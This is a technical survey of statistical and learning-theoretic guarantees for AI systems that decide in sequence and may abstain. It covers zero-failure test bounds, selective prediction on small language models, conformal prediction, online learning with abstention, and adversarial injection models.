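# Reliability guarantees for AI systems that decide in sequence and may abstain

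## What is guaranteed when a model may decline to answer?

Developers can rarely predict when a machine-learning model that labels images, answers questions or operates software will be wrong, but they can often bound its error rate. A certificate is a bound on error or harm, stated with the assumptions and confidence level under which it holds. For example, a certificate might be that at most 5% of answers are wrong, with 95% confidence, provided that new questions come from the same source as the test questions. A low error rate is easier to certify when the model may abstain, meaning that it may decline to answer or to act. Abstaining is called asking for help when a human then makes the decision.

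Much of the basic theory concerns one prediction at a time, but chatbots and software agents decide repeatedly. Their earlier decisions affect what they face next, and adversaries can choose some of their inputs. Whether a guarantee still holds under these conditions depends on what it bounds and on its assumptions about where the inputs come from.

### A test without failures

Suppose a tester runs a system on 300 independent inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who concludes from every such record that the rate is below 1% will therefore be wrong less than 5% of the time. In general, zero failures in n trials put the rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the resulting test sizes as 29 clean trials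 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

The same reasoning works when there are some failures. With k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation.

Safety tests are often too small to support the conclusions people want to draw from them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates these limits for eight public collections of harmful prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. The largest collection has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on it puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful output.

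The bound also has conditions that are easy to break. The tester must fix n beforehand, since stopping once the record looks good enough requires a different method. Trials must also be independent, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that test documents by the same author, or prompts derived from one another, can violate this. The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many repeated audits, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

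Published results of zero failures often cannot be used in the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined the figures that developers report. In one Anthropic result, each unit is a task with 30 attempts, and in one result for Google's Gemini, each unit is a challenge with 5 to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used as n. A reported "0%" with no denominator or rounding convention does not even establish that there were no failures.

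### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a model gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. The answer rate, which many papers call "coverage", is the share of inputs the model answers. The selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, and it also lowers the selective risk if the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The score does not have to be a probability for this to hold.

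Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to certify such a threshold for an already trained image classifier. Their algorithm sorts m labelled examples by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds, computing the Clopper-Pearson bound at each one from the examples that the threshold retains. Because the search tries several thresholds, one may look good by luck. The chance that at least one of the bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing (the union bound), so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability equally among the about log₂ m thresholds it tries.

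On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With roughly 5,000 labelled examples, the algorithm certified an error rate of 1%, at 99.9% confidence, while the network answered on 78% of the test images.

Whatever score is used to decide when to abstain, a model must abstain on a minimum share of inputs to reach a lower error rate. Let μ be the error rate when the model always answers and α the lower rate that the user wants. In the best case, every abstention removes an error. Abstaining on a share a of inputs then gives an error rate of (μ − a)/(1 − a), which is at most α only if a is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this minimum to language models that extract names from news text. To reach an error rate of 10%, a 72-billion-parameter model with a base error rate of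 24% has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a base error rate of 42% has to abstain on at least 35.6%.

### Eleven small models and a 20% limit

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tried to certify thresholds for eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The confidence score was simply a number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote next to its answer. There were two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which is grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. (In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. Shen shuffled them before running any model.)

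For each pair of model and question set, Shen used 200 questions for calibration and treated every distinct confidence value among them as a candidate threshold. Shen split the permitted 5% failure probability among the candidates, computed the Clopper-Pearson bound for each, and chose the lowest threshold whose bound met the risk limit. At a limit of 20%, three of the 22 pairs had a threshold that qualified.

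| Model and questions | Accuracy if it always answers | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the other 19 pairs, the model has to ask for help on every question. One of these is Gemma3-12B on ARC, even though its test accuracy of 89.2% is higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B, which is certified. The difference in certification must come from the 200 calibration questions, because the certificate depends only on them.

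At a limit of 10%, no pair passed, not even Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which is wrong only 8.2% of the time without abstaining. There were too few calibration questions to show that its error rate is below the limit. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number of distinct confidence levels in the study, a threshold that retains all 200 calibration questions passes only if the model makes 8 errors or fewer. A model with an 8.2% error rate makes about 16, and would need about 2,000 calibration questions to pass.

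A stricter threshold could work with fewer questions, since 57 retained answers without an error would be enough. But that requires a score that ranks errors lowest, and stated confidence barely does so. In the largest models, a correct answer outranks a wrong one with a probability of 0.63 to 0.66 at best, where 0.5 is chance. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every pair, however accurate the model was. Rescaling stated confidence to match observed accuracy does not help either, because any strictly increasing rescaling preserves the order of the answers and therefore the trade-offs between answer rate and selective risk.

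Shen also took thresholds chosen on ARC for the 20% limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested this way exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Three of the five had no certified threshold on ARC, so the worst figures should not count against the certificate. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points. With its threshold applied, the 7B model still answered 99.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. Kotte found much the same with other models and tasks. When the base error on the new data was above the target, fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 moves between datasets.

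### Prediction sets and exchangeability

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers, which grows when the model is unsure. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose we have a trained image classifier and 99 labelled images that were not used to train it. Each image gets a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The cut-off q is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the method returns every label whose score is at most q. The probability that this set contains the correct label, called set coverage, is at least 90%. In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted error of α, q is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,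 in ascending order.

To prove this, we add the still unknown score of the new image's correct label to the other 99 scores. If all 100 images were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. It is therefore among the 90 lowest with probability 90/100, in which case it is at most q. The 90% guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model's sets are too large to be of much use.

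The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two binary digits that are 00 or 11 with probability 1/8 each and 01 or 10 with probability 3/8 each. The digits are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged, but they are not independent, since a 0 is followed by a 1 three times out of four. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's successive steps are generally not even exchangeable, because each step depends on the history before it.

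Set coverage is an average over inputs, so it can meet its target even when the sets fail for an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data. The guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the coverage a user gets typically lies between 88% and 92%.

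A system can turn prediction sets into abstentions by answering only when the set holds a single label. Even if 90% of all sets contain the true label, the answers may be less than 90% accurate. If half of the sets hold one label and all the misses fall among them, 20% of the answers are wrong. Bounding the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given, requires a separate certificate.

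### Decisions in rounds

The usual model for repeated decisions is the online protocol. In each round, the system receives an input, answers or abstains, and then receives some feedback that it may use in later rounds. A round may be a turn of a conversation or a step of a task. The horizon T is the number of rounds over which a guarantee is meant to hold.

Under full feedback, the system learns the correct answer after every round, whether or not it answered. Partial feedback is more common in practice, and the system can be left learning the correct answer only when it abstains or only when it answers. A diagnostic system that passes a difficult case to a doctor gets the doctor's verdict, but may never learn whether its own diagnoses were right. A system that extracts data from invoices may get corrections on the entries it made and nothing on those it skipped.

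Guarantees also differ in their assumptions about the inputs. The strongest assumption is that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and a weaker one is that they are exchangeable. Other guarantees allow the distribution to drift, in which case online conformal methods adjust the threshold as feedback arrives. The hardest case is when an adversary chooses the inputs. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, like someone who plants hidden instructions on a web page. An adaptive adversary reacts to what the system has done so far, like a user who rewords a request after each refusal.

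### Thresholds on a line

How much harder an adversary makes learning depends on the family of rules the learner has to consider. Theorists often start by assuming realizable labels, meaning that some rule in a known family gives the correct label in every round, but the learner does not know which one. A simple example is the family of thresholds on a line. Each rule has a cut-off c between 0 and 1, and labels a point 1 if it lies at or above c and 0 if it lies below.

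For independent inputs, the relevant measure of a family is its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1.

Learning is correspondingly quick. After n labelled points, the only region in doubt is the gap between the highest point with label 0 and the lowest point with label 1. A new point lands in this gap only if it is the highest 0 or the lowest 1 among all n + 1 points. Because the points are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1). Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of points in the gap is at most about 14, and a learner that respects the labels so far can make mistakes only on those points.

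If an adversary chooses the points and the learner must answer every time, the learner can be wrong in every round, no matter how many there are. The adversary presents 0.5 and labels it the opposite of whatever the learner answers. If the learner answered 1, the cut-off c must lie above 0.5, and the next point is 0.75. Each round halves the interval in which c can lie but never empties it, so some threshold always fits all the labels. Randomizing the answers would avoid only half of these errors on average, because an oblivious adversary can toss a coin for each label in advance and choose the points accordingly.

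The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. It is defined using binary trees with an input at each node and a branch for each of the two labels. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the family. It equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when labels are realizable, feedback is full and abstention is not allowed. For thresholds on a line, it is infinite. If the cut-off could take only 1,000 values, it would be 9, because halving 1,000 nine times, rounding down, leaves one value.

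### Four promises about a 20-turn assistant

A developer who wants to put "5%" in a guarantee for an assistant that holds 20-turn conversations could mean at least four different things by it, although one of them is not naturally expressed as a percentage.

| Promise | What it bounds | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Per turn | In each turn, the answer is wrong with probability at most 5% | One wrong answer per conversation, on average |
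| Long-run average | Over many turns, at most 5% of answers are wrong | Of 1,000 conversations, 50 are wrong in every turn |
| Total mistakes | At most 10 wrong answers, say, over the whole horizon, whatever the inputs | All 10 fall in one conversation |
| Whole conversation | The probability of any wrong answer in the 20 turns is at most 5% | One conversation in 20 contains an error, or several |

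An assistant that abstains in every turn keeps all four promises, so none of them means much without an answer rate next to it.

The per-turn guarantee barely limits the share of conversations that contain an error. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns, each with an error rate of exactly 5%. If the errors always occur together, 5% of conversations contain an error. If no two errors occur in the same conversation, every conversation contains exactly one. If errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Lin and colleagues prove that step success rates don't determine the task success rate, using an example with two steps and a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds with probability 1/2 in both cases, so multiplying gives the same wrong answer of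 1/4.

A developer could get the whole-conversation guarantee by limiting the error probability of each turn to 0.25% and adding up the 20 probabilities. Certifying that limit takes 1,197 independent turns without an error. Testing whole conversations takes 59 conversations without an error, or 1,180 turns, so the effort is nearly the same. But testing whole conversations only requires the conversations to be independent of one another, so the turns within each can depend on each other in any way.

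## What does an online learner gain by abstaining?

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of c. If the best available answer is wrong with probability e, giving it has an expected loss of e, so abstaining has a lower expected loss exactly when e is greater than c. This is Chow's rule, which Chow derived for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

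With two possible labels, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so abstaining is never worthwhile if its penalty is above 1/2, where an error has a penalty of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where the penalty for abstaining is c = 0.2, in which a system answers only if one label has a probability above 80%. It also notes that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the system only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold.

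*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes grading language models with a confidence target t stated in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score when the model's probability of being right is above t, which is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. (For t = 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Developers can also set the score for abstaining during training. In the experiments of *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

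Chow's rule requires some knowledge of the probability of error. When an adversary chooses the inputs, that probability may not exist, and the learner then has to rely on what earlier rounds have ruled out.

### One correct rule among 1,000

Suppose the learner has a list of N rules, one of which is always correct, and sees the correct label after each round. The halving algorithm never abstains. It predicts the label chosen by the majority of the rules that have not yet been wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 9 for N = 1,000.

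In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) allow the learner no mistakes. Their enumeration algorithm starts with N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it abstains and receives the correct label. Each label eliminates at least one rule, so the algorithm abstains at most N − 1 times. It needs no feedback on its answers, because any answer on which all the remaining rules agree must be right.

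This kind of learning is useful when a learner's own choices determine what data it sees. In one example, a traveller chooses between three routes whose costs depend on three unknown weights. The traveller tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits weights that put the top route at 14. A traveller who trusts this estimate will keep taking the middle route and never find out that the top one costs 12. A learner that tracks which costs follow from the data would recognize that it can't yet work out the top route's cost, and would try that route.

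But ruling out mistakes altogether can require many abstentions. If exactly one of 1,000 possible inputs has the label 1, a learner that answers 0 until it is wrong makes one mistake in total, while a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain on 999 inputs.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed how much allowing a single mistake can reduce the number of abstentions. In each round, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules favour each label. If the minority has fewer than √N rules, the learner answers with the majority, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention removes at least √N rules, whichever label is correct, so the learner abstains at most √N times before the mistake. The mistake leaves only the minority's rules, of which there are fewer than √N, and the enumeration algorithm can handle them with fewer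 than √N further abstentions. The total is at most 2√N, which for 1,000 rules means 63 abstentions instead of 999. With k permitted mistakes, the same approach gives a limit of (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)).

The problem resembles a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up, but with two you can skip floors until the first egg breaks. The best strategy is to skip fewer floors each time, and adjusting the learner's threshold in the same way lowers the limit from 2√N to about √(2N), or 45 for 1,000 rules.

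Counting votes becomes impractical when there are too many rules. Suppose a filter should flag any message that contains a trigger word, and any of 100 candidate words could be triggers. That makes 2^100 possible rules. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm that tracks only which words are triggers, which are harmless and which are undecided. It abstains if a message has no known trigger and exactly one undecided word, and it flags messages with two or more undecided words. Each abstention settles one word. A mistake settles at least two, since it shows that all the undecided words in the message were harmless. The filter therefore makes at most 50 mistakes, and at most 100 mistakes and abstentions combined. Without abstaining, the standard guarantee is at most 100 mistakes.

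### The exact trade-off, and infinite families

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any family of rules, including infinite ones. The extended Littlestone dimension is the number of rounds in which an adversary can force a learner to err or abstain when the learner must guarantee at most k mistakes.

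The definition extends the trees used to define the ordinary Littlestone dimension. At each node, the adversary also marks one branch as the label to reveal if the learner abstains. If the learner answers, the adversary reveals the opposite of that answer. The dimension is the largest m for which some tree has at least m rounds on every path with at most k mistakes. The optimal deterministic learner computes the dimension that would remain after each possible answer, if that answer were wrong, and after an abstention. It then chooses the option with the lowest dimension.

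For N rules, the dimension is at most the largest t for which the sum of binomial coefficients C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) is at most N. For thresholds on a line, the dimension equals this bound. The table shows the values of both formulas for 1,000 rules.

| Permitted mistakes | Simple limit on abstentions, any 1,000 rules | Mistakes plus abstentions in the worst case, 1,000 thresholds |
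|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 (halving) | 9 |

Most of the gain comes from permitting the first mistake. The best number of mistakes to permit depends on the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for an abstention, the worst-case total penalty for the thresholds is 99.9 with no mistakes permitted, 5.3 with one, 3.6 with two and 3.9 with three.

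In some infinite families, abstentions can't replace mistakes at all. One example is the family of rules that give the label 1 to at most one point in an infinite set. A learner that may be wrong once never has to abstain, but a learner that may never be wrong can be forced to abstain without end. For thresholds that can lie anywhere on the line, the dimension is infinite for every k. The adversary who keeps halving the interval can force either a mistake or an abstention in every round. (Thresholds become learnable if an adversary inserts only some of the inputs and abstaining on those is free, as in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026).)

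Wrong labels also raise the number of mistakes a learner must permit itself. Suppose the labels may contradict the best rule on up to l inputs. A learner that permits itself fewer than l mistakes may then have to abstain forever, even if the family contains only one rule. The adversary can contradict the rule each time the learner follows it, and will still have a contradiction left when the learner has used up its mistakes. If the learner permits itself k ≥ l mistakes and the family has N rules, the learner makes at most e(k + 1)N^(1/(k+1−l)) mistakes and abstentions in total. For 1,000 rules and l = 5, this bound is about 16,300 when k = 5 and about 217 when k = 7.

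### When every expert makes mistakes

When no rule is nearly always right, as is often the case, the theory of prediction with expert advice compares the learner with the best of N experts, which may be rules, models or people. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert.

The standard algorithm is Hedge, also called exponential weights. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. If experts with 70% of the total weight predict 1, Hedge predicts 1 with probability 0.7. It must randomize because an adversary who can foresee the learner's predictions can make all of them wrong. If one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, one of them is right at least half the time, so a learner that is wrong in all T rounds has regret of at least T/2.

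With a suitable η, Hedge has an expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). For 100 experts and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,517 more mistakes than the best expert makes.

A learner that must always answer can't do much better, as a sequence of coin tosses shows. If the same two experts face a million random labels, any learner makes 500,000 mistakes on average, while whichever expert does better makes about 400 fewer. Suppose the learner may also abstain, and each abstention counts as 0.4 of a mistake. Abstaining every time then gives a total loss of 400,000, about 99,600 less than the better expert's. So abstaining reduces the loss on the same sequences that are hard for Hedge, those in which the experts' advice is no better than a coin toss.

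### A price just below that of a coin toss

*Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) used this to remove the dependence on T. Its learner keeps Hedge's weights, but if the label with more support has a share p of the weight, the learner abstains with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise gives that label. With a 70% share, it abstains 60% of the time.

At c = 0.4, this learner's expected loss in such a round is 0.24 if the majority is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for Hedge. The learner's expected loss is lower by 0.06 in both cases, and in general by (1 − 2c)(1 − p).

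The proof compares these losses with the decline in the experts' total weight. The mix loss of a round is the number m such that the round multiplies the total weight by e^(−ηm). The total weight starts at N and can't fall below the weight of the best expert, so the mix losses add up to at most the best expert's loss plus (log N)/η.

Hedge's expected loss can exceed the mix loss by up to η/8 per round, or ηT/8 over T rounds. Choosing η to balance this excess against the log N/η term gives the √T bound. With abstention, the learner saves enough to cover the excess in every round, as long as η is at most 1 − 2c. In the example with a 70% share and η = 0.2, the mix losses are about 0.28 and 0.68, and the abstaining learner's loss stays below both. Only the log N/η term remains, so setting η = 1 − 2c gives an expected regret of at most log N/(1 − 2c).

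For 100 experts and c = 0.4, the regret bound is about 23 however many rounds are played, compared with 1,517 for Hedge over a million rounds. The bound grows as c approaches 1/2, reaching 230 at c = 0.49 and 2,303 at c = 0.499. At c = 0.499, Hedge with its usual learning rate has the better guarantee for a million rounds. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove that, for c between 1/4 and 1/2, no algorithm can improve on the smaller of this bound and Hedge's by more than a constant factor. For an infinite family with Littlestone dimension L, they bound the regret by L log(eT/L)/(1 − 2c), which grows only logarithmically with T.

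A learner with a regret of 23 can still give many wrong answers. If the best expert errs in 10% of a million rounds, the learner's expected total loss is at most 100,023. In principle, that could come from 100,023 mistakes, or from about 250,000 abstentions and no mistakes. The bound also holds only on average over the learner's random choices, although *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) later proved a version that holds with high probability.

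Other work limits abstentions separately. In *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (2021), the learner picks a point in a ball and an adversary sets a linear cost for it. If the cost vectors have length at most 1, the expected total cost of abstaining over T rounds is at most 20√T.

The same effect appears when the learner works from past records instead of in rounds. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a policy may decline to choose between two treatments and receives a small bonus for doing so. With n records, its regret against the best policy that always chooses is of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n without the bonus.

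Researchers have also extended abstention to bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (2024) studies this setting without expert advice. *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (2024) includes expert advice and treats abstaining as an action with a reward of zero, while other rewards range from −1 to 1.

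### When abstaining hides the answer

Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner sees the correct label even after it abstains. In *Online Learning with Abstention*, Cortes, De Salvo and colleagues (2018) study the harder case in which the learner sees the label only when it answers. Each of their K experts consists of a predictor and a region of inputs on which it abstains. In each round, the learner picks an expert and answers or abstains as that expert does. If it answers, it can use the label to compute every expert's loss, but if it abstains, it knows only the losses of the experts that also abstain, which are all c.

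For inputs chosen by an adversary, their algorithm EXP3-ABS divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which makes the loss estimates correct on average. Its regret is at most √(2(c² + 1)T log K). With 100 experts, c = 0.4 and a million rounds, the bound is about 3,270. It can't be compared directly with 23, because here the best expert may abstain too. Neu and Zhivotovskiy leave open whether the dependence on T can be removed in this setting.

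The obvious method can fail badly even when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It tracks each expert's average loss, updates it whenever that expert's loss is visible, and picks the expert with the lowest average after allowing for uncertainty. Suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3 and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, expert A is wrong 10% of the time and expert B 30%. Above 0.5, A abstains and B is always right. B is better overall, with an average loss of 0.15 against A's 0.20.

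If many of the first inputs happen to be below 0.5, the learner starts choosing A. It then abstains on every input above 0.5 and never observes that B is correct on those inputs. Its estimate for B stays near 0.30, so it can keep choosing A and losing 0.05 per round, or 50,000 over a million rounds. Cortes and colleagues prove that this bias can make regret grow in proportion to T.

One safe remedy is to transfer information only between experts whose abstention regions are nested. If expert B abstains wherever expert A does, the learner can see B's loss whenever it chooses A. Few pairs of experts meet this condition, so the algorithm UCB-GT also updates an expert if, judging by past inputs, the chosen expert rarely abstains where the other would answer. The allowed frequency of such abstentions shrinks over time, which keeps the bias small.

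Cortes and colleagues tested UCB-GT on ten datasets, with 2,100 experts, 10,000 rounds and abstention costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In every case, it had lower regret than the method restricted to nested regions. On most datasets it came close to an algorithm that sees every label. As expected, the chosen experts abstained less often when abstaining cost more.

The feedback can also be reversed, so that the learner sees the correct label only when it abstains. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) compares a learner in this position with the rule that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes. For any μ between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees at most T^μ mistakes over T rounds, with about T^(1−μ) more abstentions than that rule, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, a learner could limit its mistakes to 1,000 with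 roughly 1,000 extra abstentions, or to 32 with roughly 32,000. The paper also shows that this dependence on T is the best possible, so if either count stays fixed as T grows, the other must grow in proportion to T.

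## Can a learner stay reliable when an adversary inserts inputs?

Many real streams of inputs fall between wholly random and wholly hostile. Most of a clinic's patients have familiar complaints, but a few have symptoms the doctor has never seen. Most messages reaching a filter are ordinary, but some come from people trying to get past it. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model for such streams in which an adversary may insert as many inputs as it likes.

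Before the first round, the adversary fixes a distribution of clean inputs and picks the correct rule from a family that the learner knows. In each round, it either injects an input of its choice or lets through a fresh draw from the clean distribution, and it must decide before seeing the draw. The learner answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Labels are correct even on injected inputs, so the model is called clean-label injection. The learner is not told which inputs were injected.

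A wrong answer counts as a mistake in every round, but an abstention counts only in a clean round, where it is called a false abstention. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, by Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, gives an example that fits this scoring well. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait until the condition has been evaluated. A wrong guess wastes work on any program. Waiting gives up a speed gain on an ordinary program, but on a hostile one it loses nothing compared with a processor that never guesses.

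The learner can count its mistakes, but neither it nor someone who later audits its log can count its false abstentions, because neither is told which rounds were clean.

### Thresholds and intervals

Clean rounds don't protect a learner that must always answer, because the adversary can inject an input in every round. For thresholds on a line, the adversary can keep halving the interval as before, and the learner can be wrong every time. Goel and colleagues note that an adversary can force mistakes in a fixed share of rounds for exactly those families that contain threshold problems of unlimited size.

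Abstaining helps with thresholds if abstentions on injected inputs aren't penalized. A learner that answers only when all thresholds consistent with the labels so far agree never makes a mistake, and it abstains only in the gap between the highest input labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1. Truthful labels on injected inputs can only narrow this gap, so the i-th clean input lands in it with probability at most 2/i, just as it would without injections. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 28 abstentions on clean inputs on average. The bound also holds against an adaptive adversary, because it can choose when the clean inputs arrive but not what they are.

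For richer families of rules, a learner that predicts only when all the remaining rules agree can end up abstaining almost all the time. Suppose an input has the label 1 if it lies in either of two intervals, and clean inputs hardly ever fall in the second one. Until the learner sees an example from the second interval, that interval could be almost anywhere, so the remaining rules disagree about nearly every new input.

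A better learner for this family answers with a label whenever the nearest past inputs on both sides share it. Each mistake adds two changes of label along the line, and two intervals allow only four, so the learner makes at most two mistakes. Its false abstentions still grow only with log T. The learners for general families also risk a mistake only when it would teach them a lot.

### A measure of what is still undecided

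Even a learner that knows the clean distribution can fail if it replaces the family with a finite list of rules and runs the halving algorithm on that list. The learner can choose the list so that each member of the family agrees with some rule on nearly all clean inputs. But the two may disagree often on injected inputs, so truthful labels there can contradict every rule on the list.

Goel and colleagues instead use shattering probabilities. A set of rules shatters k inputs if its rules can label them in all 2^k possible ways. The shattering probability ρ_k is the chance that the rules still under consideration shatter k fresh clean inputs. ρ_1 is the chance that these rules disagree about the next clean input, and ρ_k is zero for every k above the family's VC dimension d.

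The learner of Blanchard and colleagues combines these probabilities in one number, the potential, with a weight b that the designer chooses:

1 + bρ₁ + b²ρ₂ + … + b^d ρ_d

When an input arrives, the learner computes how much potential would remain if the label were 0 and how much if it were 1. It abstains if both amounts are above three quarters of the current potential. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more potential. It discards rules only after a mistake, dropping those that would have made the same mistake.

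For thresholds with clean inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the potential is 1 + bg, where g is the width of the gap. If b is 1,000, the potential starts at 1,001. If the first input is 0.5, either label would leave a potential of 501, far below three quarters of 1,001, so the learner answers even though it can only guess. An adversary that keeps injecting the midpoint of the gap can make the learner wrong ten times in a row. The gap is then 1/1,024 wide and the potential is about 1.98. At the next midpoint, either label would leave about 1.49, just above three quarters of 1.98, so the learner abstains. By this point, a clean input has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the gap.

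The bound on mistakes for a general family follows from the range of the potential. The potential starts at (1 + b)^d or less, and it can't fall below 1 because the correct rule always remains. The learner answers only if one of the two labels would leave at most three quarters of the potential, and it gives the other label. Each mistake therefore cuts the potential to at most three quarters of its previous value, so the learner makes at most d log(1 + b)/log(4/3) mistakes, whatever the adversary does.

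The bound on false abstentions comes from splitting the rules into those that give the current input x the label 0 and those that give it the label 1. If both groups shatter the same k inputs, all the rules together shatter those k inputs plus x. The potentials of the two groups therefore add up to at most the current potential plus an extra term, which measures how often x can join a shattered set. When the learner abstains, the two potentials add up to more than one and a half times the current potential, so the extra term is more than half the current potential.

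This is rare for a clean x. A clean x together with k fresh clean inputs is k + 1 fresh clean inputs, so the part of the extra term for sets of size k averages b^k ρ_{k+1}, which is 1/b times the next term of the potential. The whole extra term therefore averages at most 1/b of the potential, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds half of the potential with probability at most 2/b. The expected number of false abstentions over T rounds is at most 2T/b.

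For a family with VC dimension 10 and a horizon of a million rounds, setting b = 1,000,000 limits the learner to 480 mistakes and 2 expected false abstentions. Setting b = 1,000 halves the mistake limit to 240 but raises the limit on expected false abstentions to 2,000. A larger b is usually better, because the mistake limit grows only with the logarithm of b. At b = 100 million, the limits are 640 mistakes and 0.02 expected false abstentions, so the chance of any false abstention is at most 2%.

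The 2023 learner tracked one shattering probability at a time. It began with ρ_d, moved to ρ_{d−1} once ρ_d was below T^(−d), and continued down to ρ₁. Each level had its own mistake allowance, for a total of order d² log T, or about 1,400 in the same example, with at most 60 false abstentions. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the dependence on d should be linear, and the combined potential confirms this.

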